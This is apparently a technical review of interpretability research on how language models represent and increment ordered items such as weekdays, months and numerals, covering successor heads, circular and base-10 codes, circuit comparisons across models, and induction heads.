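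If weekdays have their own code, a circle is a natural candidate. The original weekday study had already suggested that a matrix could increment days by rotating them, and *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found circles of this kind inside several models. The researchers also started from sparse autoencoders. These have trouble with features that need two dimensions, like a position on a circle, because they can only use single directions. When the researchers trained an autoencoder on artificial data in the shape of a circle, its directions spread out around the circle. So they grouped directions that pointed in similar ways and looked at what each group represented together.

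Researchers sorted roughly 25,000 autoencoder features from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small into 1,000 groups and inspected about half of the groups by eye. One group contained the seven weekdays, arranged in order around a circle. Another contained the months, and a third contained the years of the twentieth century. Using the same approach, they also found circles for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B, a much larger model released in 2023. A great many other groups had no obvious shape, and the researchers wrote that it was unclear why they found so few clear cases.

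For a successor head, circles would be convenient. Put weekday number n at the point

(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

and a rotation of 360/7, or about 51 degrees, takes every day to the next one. Sunday goes to Monday like any other step, so the end of the week needs no special treatment. If the circle of months lies in a separate plane, the same matrix can turn that plane by its own angle, which is one way a single matrix could increment several lists. A weekday circle would also explain why mod-10 edits have no effect on weekdays. Layer 7 comes before head 9.1, so that head could use the weekday circle, but whether it rotates it is a separate matter.

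Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Each model had to choose its answer from the days of the week or the months of the year.

| Model | Weekday questions right | Month questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

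GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, which would get about 7 weekday problems and 12 month problems right. A model can therefore have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

Of Mistral's 19 wrong answers on the months, 17 are exactly one month too early, such as April when the answer is May. If the model had memorised the answer to each question separately, there would be no particular reason for its errors to be off by one. The errors are consistent with a model that calculates a position slightly too early in the sequence, but they don't show whether that position is on a circle or a number line.

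In the main experiment, the researchers took the vector at the day named in the question, moved its point on the circle to a different day, and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole vector from a question about the other day. When they moved the point to places where no weekday lies, the angle around the circle largely determined Mistral's answer. The circle seems to be continuous, since "very early on Monday" falls a little towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

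This is good evidence that the circle carries the identity of the day into the calculation. The experiment gives less support to the paper's stronger claim that the circle is the fundamental unit of the calculation. Intervening at the position of the day itself shows what goes into the calculation, but not whether the model then rotates the circle or first converts the day into something else.

### Where the circles come from

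The circles may arise for reasons unrelated to calculation. How often two month names appear near each other in text depends only on how far apart the months are in the calendar, so April and May appear together as often as September and October. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that word embeddings trained on statistics with this symmetry must arrange the months in a circle, and they report that the prediction matches large language models. The circle persists even after they remove every sentence containing two months, because other words, presumably including seasonal ones, carry the same pattern.

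*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to many other kinds of symmetry and recovers the circle of months as a special case. If both papers are right, any model that learns ordinary word statistics will have the circles, even if it never has to work out what comes four months after January. That would explain GPT-2's results. It would also mean that finding a circle in a new model is only weak evidence of how that model counts.

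Researchers still disagree about what shape the weekdays form in a model's activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tests models partly on questions about weekdays and months, and argues that edits to activations should follow curves like the ones these concepts form. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes that the shape is a ring. It averages the vectors for each day and draws a closed curve through the seven averages. For every curve it fitted, the shortest closed route through the averages visits the days in calendar order. Seven points allow 360 different closed routes, so this is very unlikely to be an accident. But the model could still be using only the seven points and never the curve between them.

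### Adding months in base ten

The most direct test of what a model does after forming a circular representation is in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the models above, questions such as "What month is six months after August?", along with similar questions about weekdays and 24-hour time and plain sums such as "6+8=". The model could rotate the circle from August straight to February, or it could compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 into February.

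The model's errors fit a sum better than a circle. If the model were moving around a circle, a step that crosses from December to January would be no harder than any other. The table gives the model's accuracy by the size of the sum, counting January and Monday as 1.

| Task | Sum within the first cycle | Sum in the second cycle | Sum in the third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
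| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

The team used distributed alignment search, which learns a small subspace (a handful of directions) at some point in the model, such that copying its contents from one question to another changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts. They ran it separately on each of the four types of question, and each time the model combined the two inputs in the same place, the MLP of layer 18 at the last token of the prompt. The answer appeared there immediately afterwards. The team could not reliably find a circle at that position until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the inputs.

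They also copied activations between different types of question. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". For months, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own, and it worked at least 40% of the time for all three cyclic tasks. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a plain sum, made the model output 14 (or, strangely, 114) in over 60% of cases, and never a month.

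Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, so they would be the same point on a twelve-month circle. But their activations gave different numbers when copied into a plain addition problem, so the model had kept the two sums distinct, which a purely cyclic code can't do. Even for month questions that the model gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October" (a sum of 30), the copied activations gave the correct sum in 63% of trials. In those trials, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back into a month.

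The addition itself uses number features with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The researchers identified these from all periods between 1 and 150 using probes trained only on plain sums. None of them matches the 7 days of a week or the 12 months of a year. The periods of 2, 5 and 10 carry the last digit, so they overlap with the mod-10 features in successor heads. Editing the features changed the model's answers to calendar questions. For example, four months after March is July (3 + 4 = 7), but the model should answer June if an edit sets the sum to 6. Such edits worked across the tasks, but the researchers had to make them ten times as strong as the natural signal, so other parts of the model were probably still favouring the original answer.

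Most of this computation depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while keeping them and removing the rest of the MLP's neurons left it at 86%. The 16 neurons that mattered for months and the 15 that mattered for weekdays were all among the 28. One of the 28 responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June.

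For Llama-3.1-8B, the evidence supports a shared base-10 code for the calculation and separate circles for storing the items. The result fits with what Engels and colleagues found, because they intervened at the position where the circle goes in, and Feucht and colleagues also found circles there. But it contradicts the idea that the model calculates with the circle. Feucht and colleagues don't claim that the mechanism extends to other models, and they tested only forward steps.

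This result is only weak evidence about successor heads. Here an MLP adds two numbers at the end of a question, while a successor head changes one item by a fixed amount and has no second number to read. A model might well use different parts for the two tasks. There is a hint of this in Mistral 7B. When Engels and colleagues broke down the model's vectors for weekday questions, they gave "tomorrow" its own term, separate from the circles.

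Weekdays are a difficult case in this study too. The model processes them with the shared neurons but does not seem to number them from Monday as 1. When the team copied activations between weekday questions and sums, the results made sense only with Monday as 5. When they steered with the number features, the results were most consistent with Saturday as 0. The team calls this messy and doesn't claim to understand it. The two numberings may agree in the last digit, since counting from Monday as 5 makes Saturday 10. The model's output vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday are also most similar to those for 16 and 17, whose last digits match Tuesday as 6 and Wednesday as 7.

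This suggests another possible reason why mod-10 edits failed on weekdays in successor heads. An edit meant to turn Monday into Thursday would normally remove the feature for 1 and add the feature for 4. If the model stores Monday as 5, the edit removes a feature that isn't there and leaves the feature for 5 in place. This explanation is a guess, since the two studies used different models, and it doesn't cover letters. It would be easy to test by repeating the weekday edits with each of the ten possible starting digits. If one of them worked, weekdays would use the same features as numerals. If none did, the case for a separate weekday code would be much stronger.

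## What successor heads do in ordinary text and in other models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from a head's weights or from prompts that researchers wrote to make a model count. Neither shows what the head does in ordinary text, where the model has to find the right item to attend to on its own. Gould and colleagues therefore ran Pythia-1.4B on random extracts from the Pile, the large text collection EleutherAI trained it on, and looked for places where its successor head, L12H0, improved the prediction.

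### One head in 65,000 predictions

They took 128 extracts of 512 tokens and treated every position as a separate prediction, which gives about 65,000. At each one they measured the head's direct effect, meaning what it adds straight to the final vector. Because that vector is a sum, a researcher can run the model as usual, subtract the head's output at the very end and add the head's average output instead. The later layers still receive the real output, so only the direct contribution changes. (The main text of the paper describes a different procedure under this name, but the appendix gives this definition, and the results only make sense with it.)

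A winning case is a position where ablating the successor head lowers the correct token's logit more than ablating any other head does. A loss-reducing case is one where ablating the head raises the model's loss, meaning the model gives the correct token a lower probability. The researchers then looked at which tokens the head attended to in these cases and sorted them with four rules.

| Behaviour | When a case counts | Example |
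|---|---|---|
| Succession | The correct token is the successor of one of the five most attended tokens | "14- and" continues with "15" |
| Acronym | The correct token is an acronym ending in the first letter of the most attended token | "Microsoft Test Manager (" continues with "MT" |
| Copying | The correct token is itself among the five most attended tokens | A word from earlier in the text recurs |
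| Greater-than | Succession does not apply, but the correct token comes later in a list than one of the five most attended tokens | The head attends to "first" and the text continues with "third" |

Succession accounts for 38.2% of the head's total reduction in loss. The other three behaviours together account for about 33%, and the remaining 28.7% fits none of the rules. Succession is also the most common behaviour among the winning cases, where copying is rare.

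Some of the winning cases don't look like counting prompts. In a medical paper, the head helps predict that citation 3 follows citation 2. After "boxazomycin A and" it promotes "B", and after "More than two-" it promotes "thirds". The last example isn't in any of the lists Gould's team scored, but it fits the earlier finding that these heads track an item's position in a list better than they track which list it belongs to.

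The 38.2% may include some accidental matches. The rules are based on where the head attended and what came next, not on what the head wrote, so a page full of numbers will sometimes satisfy the succession rule by chance. The percentages also cover only the cases where the head helped. For example, the next word after "Monday" is often "morning", and they leave out the cases where a head makes the prediction slightly worse by promoting "Tuesday" there.

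Gould and colleagues repeated the analysis with other kinds of ablation. They measured the head's indirect effect, which acts through later layers, and its total effect, which combines the direct and indirect effects. For each, they replaced the head's output with either its average or its output on a random piece of text.

| Effect and replacement | Succession | Acronyms | Greater-than | Copying |
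|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, random text | 33% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Total, average | 27% | 8.2% | 10% | 8.4% |
| Total, random text | 30% | 6.5% | 11% | 6.2% |
| Indirect, average | 6.5% | 2.8% | 12% | 9.0% |
| Indirect, random text | 5.8% | 2.7% | 11% | 8% |

Succession falls from about a third to about 6% when only the head's indirect effect is counted. This bears on the dispute over GPT-2 Small, where Lan, Torr and Barez suspected that a later MLP does most of the incrementing. If L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B mainly supplied material for a later MLP to increment, succession should show up strongly in its indirect effect. It doesn't, so the head probably writes the successor itself, though the two models could differ.

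### One matrix, several jobs

The acronym cases are surprising. In "Microsoft Test Manager (", the head attends to "Test" and promotes "MT", a token that ends in T. The same matrix has to take the letter "T" towards "U" for succession and the word "Test" towards tokens ending in "T" for acronyms. It can do both only if the vectors for a letter and for a word that begins with it differ enough for the matrix to map them to different outputs.

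Gould and colleagues called this the cleanest example yet of one component in a large language model with two distinct jobs. They noted that the jobs can compete, since a text that mentions "the First Limited Corporation" could continue with either "Second" or "FLC". It is unknown why one head does both. In their examples, all the acronyms and many of the list numbers come right after an opening bracket. The head may have learned to act at that point in a text and write whichever continuation fits the word it attends to, but this is a guess that the paper doesn't test.

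A head that increments items from many lists can therefore do other things too. Deleting L12H0 to stop the model from counting, for example, would probably also make it worse at acronyms.

### Numbered lists

In the Pile experiment, Gould and colleagues started from places where the head helped and examined what was happening there. They also tested the reverse, whether this head is the one that matters when a text needs a successor. They collected 64 prompts from real documents in which the next token continues a numbered list, including lettered points, footnote markers and lists in lower-case Roman numerals. L12H0 was the winning head in all 64.

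One example comes from a list of legal references. The item begins with "[9]", gives a date containing the numbers 28 and 1972, and ends with "16." before the next bracket opens. The correct next number is 10, and to promote it the head has to attend to the 9 rather than the three later numbers. This is the best evidence that succession in this model works across prompts as well as across items, because nobody fixed the attention by hand.

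If the 64 prompts were a random sample of numbered lists, a perfect score would put the true failure rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. The paper gives no rule for selecting them, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The paper presents the result as evidence that the head is necessary for numbered lists, but the test doesn't establish this. A winning head has the largest direct effect of any head. The test doesn't compare it with the MLPs or show whether the model still gets the answer right without it.

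GPT-2 Small relies on head 9.1 more for some sequences than for others. When Lan and colleagues removed the head from their pruned circuit, performance on numerals fell sharply. Removing it from the intact model lowered the numeral score by only 9%, because other parts of the model could compensate. In the intact model, the score fell by 30% for number words and 44% for months, so the other parts mostly can't compensate on sequences like "May, June, July".

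### What numerals, number words and months share

Lan and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 Small uses the same circuit for all three lists. For each list they built 1,536 prompts from the same sentences, changing only the items, and used only values from 1 to 12 so that the numbers would match the months. They pruned the model as far as they could while keeping about 80% of its score. Four heads were important for every list. Three are the heads described earlier (4.4, 7.11 and 9.1), and the fourth is head 0.1, which recognises repeated tokens of any kind.

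The table shows the results of a transfer test, with each circuit's score on each list given as a percentage of the full model's score. The last row is a control, a 26-head circuit for identifying which person in a sentence receives an object. It contains none of the three sequence heads.

| Circuit | On numerals | On number words | On months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
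| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Name-tracking | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The circuits for the three lists share some parts, but months need fewer parts. The number-word circuit handles all three lists and contains all but one of the numeral circuit's heads, while the months circuit gets less than half of the full score on numerals or number words. The 114% arises because pruning also removed heads that were working against the correct month.

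Lan and colleagues also tried the alphabet and descending sequences, and found a few shared parts but more differences. The mod-10 edits also failed on some lists, including letters.

Head 9.1 also gives odd results for months. Out of the whole vocabulary, the tokens it promotes most strongly for "78" are 79, 80 and 81, as expected. For "six" they are "seventh", "eighth" and "seven". For "August" they are "ighth", "eighth" and "ninth", with no month among them. The paper's measure counts a success when the right token is among the top five, and by that measure the head does not increment months at all. But it is the only head in the model that tends to turn a month into the next ordinal word, such as "February" into "third", which it does 31% of the time.

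This probably doesn't contradict the weekday study, where a reduced model built around the same head got eleven months right, because September can score higher than the other eleven months while several ordinal words score higher still. The reduced model kept two later components, which may make it choose a month rather than an ordinal. So in GPT-2 Small, the head seems to supply "next position" for months, and other parts of the model seem to mostly determine which list the answer comes from.

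Lan and colleagues tested how widely Llama-2-7B uses the parts its circuits share. Each of their three circuits has 80 to 90 of the model's 1,024 heads. Setting the heads of any one circuit to zero made the model fail on at least 96% of the sequences that count up in steps of 1, 2, 3, 10 or 100, and on at least 92% of two-digit additions and subtractions. Removing 100 random heads made it fail on between 3% and 28% of the sequences and between 20% and 33% of the sums.

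They take this as a sign that counting and arithmetic share circuits. But the groups are large, so they may include heads that the model needs for almost any task with numbers, and replacing a head's output with zero is a harsh intervention. Removing only the three most important heads (5.25, 16.0 and 20.17) had a much smaller effect. On 43 questions such as which month comes nine months after August, it spoiled 37% of the answers, while removing three random heads spoiled 13%. On 41 questions about dates, it spoiled 24%, compared with 9% for random heads. These sequence heads help with the questions, but removing them leaves most of the answers intact.

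### The same job in a different head

Gould and colleagues also found the mod-10 features in Pythia-2.8B and in a version of GPT-2 Medium that Stanford researchers had trained from scratch. They used the same settings as for Pythia-1.4B, without any tuning.

The heads themselves are less stable, even within a single model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* follows Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. Successor heads appear soon after the first 2 billion tokens, at about the same time as the models learn to complete a range of years with a later year. In Pythia-160M, the strongest successor head is head 9 of layer 5 for most of training. Near the end, it loses the behaviour as head 0 of layer 11 gains it. The model's performance on the year task doesn't get worse.

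Total successor behaviour in the year circuits also declines late in training while performance holds steady. The researchers suggest that fewer heads may each be having a larger effect. A researcher who looked for head 9 of layer 5 in the finished model would find that it no longer increments anything, and could wrongly conclude that the model had lost the mechanism. Comparisons between models, or between stages of one model, should therefore match heads by function. Gould's team searched by function, but the most sceptical study did not.

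### Choosing heads by where they attend

The sequence experiment by Xu, described earlier, was part of a larger study of whether a standard method for finding circuits gives the same result in different models. OLMo 1B and OLMoE come from the same research project and have similar training data, but OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains expert sub-networks. The study's other three tasks were name-tracking, completing a range of years, and a simple memory test in which the model reads where two people live and then must complete a sentence about one of them.

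For each task, Xu picked the heads that attended most strongly to the position the task depends on, then compared the effect of ablating them with that of ablating random heads.

The method had already worked for induction heads, which repeat patterns from earlier in the text. Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested it on models with 51 million to about a billion active parameters. It found a group of three to six induction heads in every model, and removing the group always made the model worse at repeating patterns. The method also works for some of the four newer tasks. In Pythia, ablating the five heads chosen for the year task lowered accuracy by 69 points, while ablating random heads did not lower it.

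Across the twelve combinations of task and model, however, no two had both the same kind of head as the main cause and a similar effect size. In the memory test in Pythia, ablating the five chosen heads raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, so heads that attended to the relevant position were making the answers worse. Four of the five attend mostly to the first token of the text and only weakly to the relevant city.

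On sequences, the chosen heads did more damage than the average random group in Pythia and OLMo, though not in OLMoE, and the spread of the random results weakens even that finding. In Pythia, one random group caused a drop of 73 points and another changed almost nothing, with a standard deviation of 29.5. In OLMo the standard deviation was 18. By Xu's criterion, a group of heads is a main cause only if it does at least three times the damage of random heads. The ratios for sequences are 1.8 in Pythia and 1.4 in OLMo, yet Xu's summary still lists these groups as the leading candidates in those two models. Using ten random groups mattered, because an earlier control with a single random group in Pythia caused a drop of only 3 points, which would have made the chosen heads look eleven times as damaging as random ones.

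The sequence prompts also differ from Gould's in a way that affects which heads are selected. Each prompt consists of five items, and the model predicts the next one from the position of the last item, so a head that reads that item has to attend to its own position. Xu therefore scored heads by how strongly they attend to their own position relative to other positions. The top head in Pythia puts 91% of its attention on the previous token and only 7% on its own, but its ratio is high because so little attention is left for the remaining positions. In the year and name-tracking tasks, the model has to attend to a particular word further back, and fewer heads would do so by accident.

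Most of the test sequences are numbers. Counting every possible run once gives 94 sequences of numbers, 12 of months, 7 of weekdays and 5 of ordinal words, which matches Xu's total of 118. A model could fail on every weekday sequence and its score would barely change.

### What the two results can and cannot refute

Xu's study is good evidence that finding the heads that attend to the latest item is not enough to identify the succession mechanism. It also supports the view that whole circuits for sequences differ between models. In OLMoE, heads that attend to the previous token mattered far more than the heads chosen for the task. Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models rely on such heads for many tasks, and predicts the same in Mixtral and DBRX, which are larger mixture-of-experts models. Xu notes that the evidence comes from three tasks in one model.

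But OLMoE's dependence on previous-token heads is compatible with a role for successor heads, and GPT-2 Small has both. Lan and colleagues found that its head 7.11 passes sequence information to the end of the prompt. That head also behaves like a previous-token head, and removing it from the intact model lowered the score by 47% to 62%. One kind of head can detect that the text follows a sequence while another writes the next item. Removing the previous-token heads from OLMoE raised its name-tracking accuracy by 26 points, so the ablation wasn't simply damaging the model overall.

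Xu never calculated what the heads write, so the study can't show that any of the three models lacks a successor head. Attention patterns are a sensible way to find induction heads but not successor heads, because people define induction heads partly by where they attend.

Gould and colleagues found heads with a matrix that can increment in many models, but their evidence that a model relies on such a head in ordinary text comes only from L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B. They never scored OLMo or OLMoE. A high score in a new model would establish that the head could increment, but the model might still rarely use it.

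The fairer test suggested earlier would ablate the heads with the highest successor scores in each model. Roman numerals should be left out when selecting the heads, so that they can be used to check the selection. The top heads should be ablated individually and together, and compared with random heads from the same layers. Results should be reported separately for each list, because a combined result could hide a failure on weekdays behind success on numerals. The prompts should include bare sequences, sequences scattered through sentences and numbered lists from real documents, because a head may attend to the right item in one setting and miss it in another. The test should measure the change in the correct token's logit as well as accuracy, because Xu found cases in the other tasks where ablation greatly shrank the model's margin without changing its answer.

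The most informative result would be that OLMoE continues sequences well but has no high-scoring head. It would then be an exception like GPT-2 Large, and because the two models have such different designs, that would cast real doubt on the claim that models usually count with successor heads. If OLMoE has a high-scoring head but continues sequences just as well when the head is removed, it has the mechanism but doesn't depend on it. Testing newer and larger models would also help, since even Xu's 2026 study used 2024 versions of OLMo and OLMoE, and the largest model that Gould and colleagues scored has 12 billion parameters.

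## Induction heads and copying from earlier in the text

An induction head copies from earlier in the prompt. If the text contains "A B" and later reaches A again, the head promotes B, even if the two tokens never appeared together in the training data. A successor head instead relies on an order stored in the model's weights during training, such as "Tuesday" following "Monday". In principle, induction heads can therefore handle far more tokens than successor heads, which work on a few hundred tokens in ordered lists.

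### How two heads find the earlier match

Predicting B after the text "A B C D A", where each letter stands for any token, takes two heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity into the current position's residual stream.

| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Does the mark match the current token, A? |
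|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | "after A" | yes |
| 3 | C | "after B" | no |
| 4 | D | "after C" | no |
| 5 (current) | A | "after D" | no |

The second is the induction head, which is in a later layer so that it can read the marks. At position 5, its QK circuit compares the current token with the mark at every position. Only the mark at position 2 matches, so the head attends there, and its OV circuit raises the logit of the token at that position, B. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones, as we would expect if the second head needs the first head's output.

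The comparison can be written as a formula. If the current token is s and the mark at some position is "after t", the induction head's attention score for that position is roughly

score(s, t) = e(s) · M e(t)

where e(s) and e(t) are the tokens' embeddings and M is a matrix that combines the weights of the two heads. M doesn't need to store which token follows which. It only has to give a high score when s and t are the same token and a low score when they differ, and one matrix can do this for the whole vocabulary. The OV circuit's job is just as simple, since it raises the logit of whichever token the head attends to. In a table of input tokens against output tokens, with both in list order, a successor head's highest scores are one place off the diagonal and an induction head's are on it.

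### Why researchers test with random tokens

Ordinary text can't show whether a head copies from earlier in the text. After a second "Barack", a model might promote "Obama" because "Barack Obama" appeared earlier or because it learned the pair in training. Alphabetical sequences have the same problem, since a successor head would also continue "A B C D A" with "B".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. During the second copy, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one in the first copy (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). The tokens are random so that the model is very unlikely to have memorised the pairs in the sequence, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs.

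Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, score heads on the first property. They repeat a sequence of 50 random tokens and measure the attention from each token in the second copy to the correct position in the first, averaged over 1,000 sequences. A perfect head scores 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly would score just over 0.01. The score measures only where the head attends, so a head could score well without copying anything.

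Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour because analysing weights is much harder in large models with MLPs. Calling a head in a large model an "induction head" therefore means that it passes the random-token test. Showing that it does so through the two-step mechanism requires separate evidence.

### The original evidence across models

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training, visible as a bump in the loss curve. Induction heads formed during that change, and the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers altered the architecture in ways that affected whether or when the heads could form, the improvement changed correspondingly. In small models, removing the heads greatly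 reduced the ability to use earlier text.

The paper's larger hypothesis was that induction heads produce most in-context learning, meaning everything a model picks up from its prompt. This would require a looser version of the mechanism, in which seeing a token similar to A followed by one similar to B is enough to make the model predict B after A. Olsson and colleagues called their evidence preliminary and indirect. They rated it strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but only medium and correlational for large ones. Part of their argument for large models was that many measurements changed smoothly with model size, so the simplest explanation was that the mechanism stayed the same.

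By 2022 there was good evidence that induction heads form in many models, but much weaker evidence about how much of a large model's behaviour they explain. Later work has mostly strengthened the evidence that they are common and narrowed the range of behaviour attributed to them.

### Rare words, common words and 75 circuits

If the mechanism doesn't depend on which tokens appear, a circuit found on rare words should also work on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words as a distraction, and then the first five words again. The correct answer is the target word.

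The words came from four bands, based on how often each word occurs in the Pile, Pythia's training text. Each band had 703 lowercase words, and the researchers matched word lengths across the four. A fifth condition, the control, drew on all four bands in proportion to how common the words are. To find circuits, the researchers used ACDC, an automated method that removes each edge in a model that makes little difference to the output. They ran the search on three fresh sets of prompts for every model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

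Judged by their edges, the circuits look specialised for word frequency. In all five models, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, a statistically reliable difference. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were bigger and transferred better to other bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands were only 72% accurate on the rarer ones. These results could suggest that the model needs extra parts to copy rare words.

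In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.366 between circuits from different bands and only 0.385 between circuits from the same band, so most of the variation came from running the search again.

The researchers then grouped the edges by how many of the five conditions each one appeared in. The table covers the edges found in all five, which they call the universal core, and the edges found in only one.

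| Model | Share of a circuit's edges in the universal core | Share of the full circuit's accuracy that the core keeps | Benefit of one-band edges on other bands, relative to their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 74% | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 51% | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 36% | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 39% | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 27% | 14% | 97% |

The last column matters most. If edges found only with rare words specifically helped the model copy rare words, adding them to the core should help much less with common words. In Pythia-1.4B, adding the edges found in only one frequency band raised accuracy by 76 points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by about 1 point. Without the core, these one-band edges produced no correct answers, and only 1% of them appeared in all three searches on the same band.

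The universal core of Pythia-1.4B, which contains only the edges found in all five conditions, keeps just 14% of the accuracy. That is weak evidence against a shared mechanism if the model has redundant routes. Suppose one link in the mechanism has two interchangeable routes, and each search keeps one of them at random. All five searches will keep the same route only one time in 16, so the universal core will usually lack that link. But one of the two routes will always appear in at least three conditions. When the researchers kept every edge found in at least three conditions, this larger core closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters.

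The universal core contains the parts that the two-head account predicts. Previous-token heads are heavily over-represented in it. Heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the answer are also heavily over-represented in every model above 70 million parameters, and in Pythia-1.4B all 25 of them belong to the core. Their weights connect them more strongly to earlier previous-token heads than the weights of other heads in the same layers do. This is direct evidence for the two-step mechanism in models with MLPs, for which Olsson and colleagues had relied on behavioural evidence.

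Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped internal states between bands by copying the residual stream at the last position of one prompt into a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, this changed the answer to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one. The researchers read this as causal proof that the representations are interchangeable. It seems weaker than that to me, and weaker than the transfer results, because the swap worked best in late layers (layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160M), where the last position probably already contains the answer. Two quite different mechanisms could write their answers in the same format.

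Circuits still had a small advantage on their own band, between 1.6 and 2.9 points of accuracy. The researchers attribute it to their ablation method, because it vanished when they replaced activations with zero and was no longer significant when they used averages. But a little real specialisation is still possible, because replacing activations with zero left almost no accuracy to compare in the three largest models, and with averages the one-band edges in Pythia-1.4B helped other bands only 66% as much as their own.

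In all five models, the right answer emerges in later layers when the words are rare, and the delay grows with model size, though nobody has explained why.

### Would the method have noticed a real difference?

This negative result is informative only if the method can find specialisation where it exists. To check, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall depended on MLPs.

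On those six models, the same procedure found clearly different circuits for the two rules. Edge overlap was 0.79 between searches on the same rule and 0.21 between searches on different rules, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the method can detect two separate mechanisms. But this control is an easy case, because the researchers kept only models with a clean split between the rules. It doesn't show that the method would detect a partial split in a model trained on ordinary text.

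The researchers also repeated the main analysis on subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose "is" or "are" to match a subject despite a nearer noun of the opposite number. They could match word lengths in only three bands. Edges specific to one band again helped the other bands nearly as much as their own (94% to 99%), and only Pythia-410M showed a reliable advantage for a circuit's own band, of 1.9 points. Edges found in at least three conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Unlike in the copying task, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models transfer was better from common words to rare ones. The earlier asymmetry in transfer therefore probably arose because the larger copying circuits contained more of what the smaller ones needed.

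### Keeping whole components makes circuits look better

The study also identifies a problem with how researchers usually score circuits. Suppose a circuit includes the connection from one previous-token head to one induction head. An edge-level test keeps that connection and ablates the previous-token head's other outputs. A source-level test keeps all of the previous-token head's outputs because the head belongs to the circuit.

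The second test is far more lenient. In Pythia-1.4B, the universal core scored 85 points higher at source level than at edge level, and even in Pythia-70M the difference was 22 points. A badly incomplete circuit can therefore score almost perfectly on it. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use this kind of test, including Lan and colleagues' comparison of numerals, number words and months in GPT-2 Small. Those transfer scores may therefore be too high, although we can't infer the size of the error in GPT-2 from its size in Pythia.

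The study's authors acknowledge several limits. It covers one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all text positions at once, so it can't distinguish two bands that use the same edge at different positions. It also can't detect differences between features inside a single head. With three searches per condition (the 75 copying circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time), the study could reliably detect only advantages of at least roughly 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

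The copying mechanism works for almost any token but only for one relation between tokens. When the researchers put the target before the prefix, so that the model had to copy a token from five places earlier instead of the next one, accuracy was 0%.

### Do induction heads explain few-shot learning?

Olsson and colleagues' larger hypothesis has held up less well when tested on few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several examples of a task (such as countries paired with their capitals) and then a new question. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) offers a rival explanation. It proposes that certain attention heads write a compact vector that represents the task, and that adding this vector to a prompt without useful examples makes the model perform the task anyway.

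The two kinds of head are easy to confuse because, on few-shot prompts, the heads with the largest effect attend to the answers in the examples, much as an induction head would. But in GPT-J, an open model from 2021, some of these heads did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To identify function-vector heads, they scrambled the answers in the examples, replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples, and measured how far the right answer's probability recovered. They took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. The scores were still correlated, and a typical function-vector head scored higher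 on induction than about 90% to 95% of all heads.

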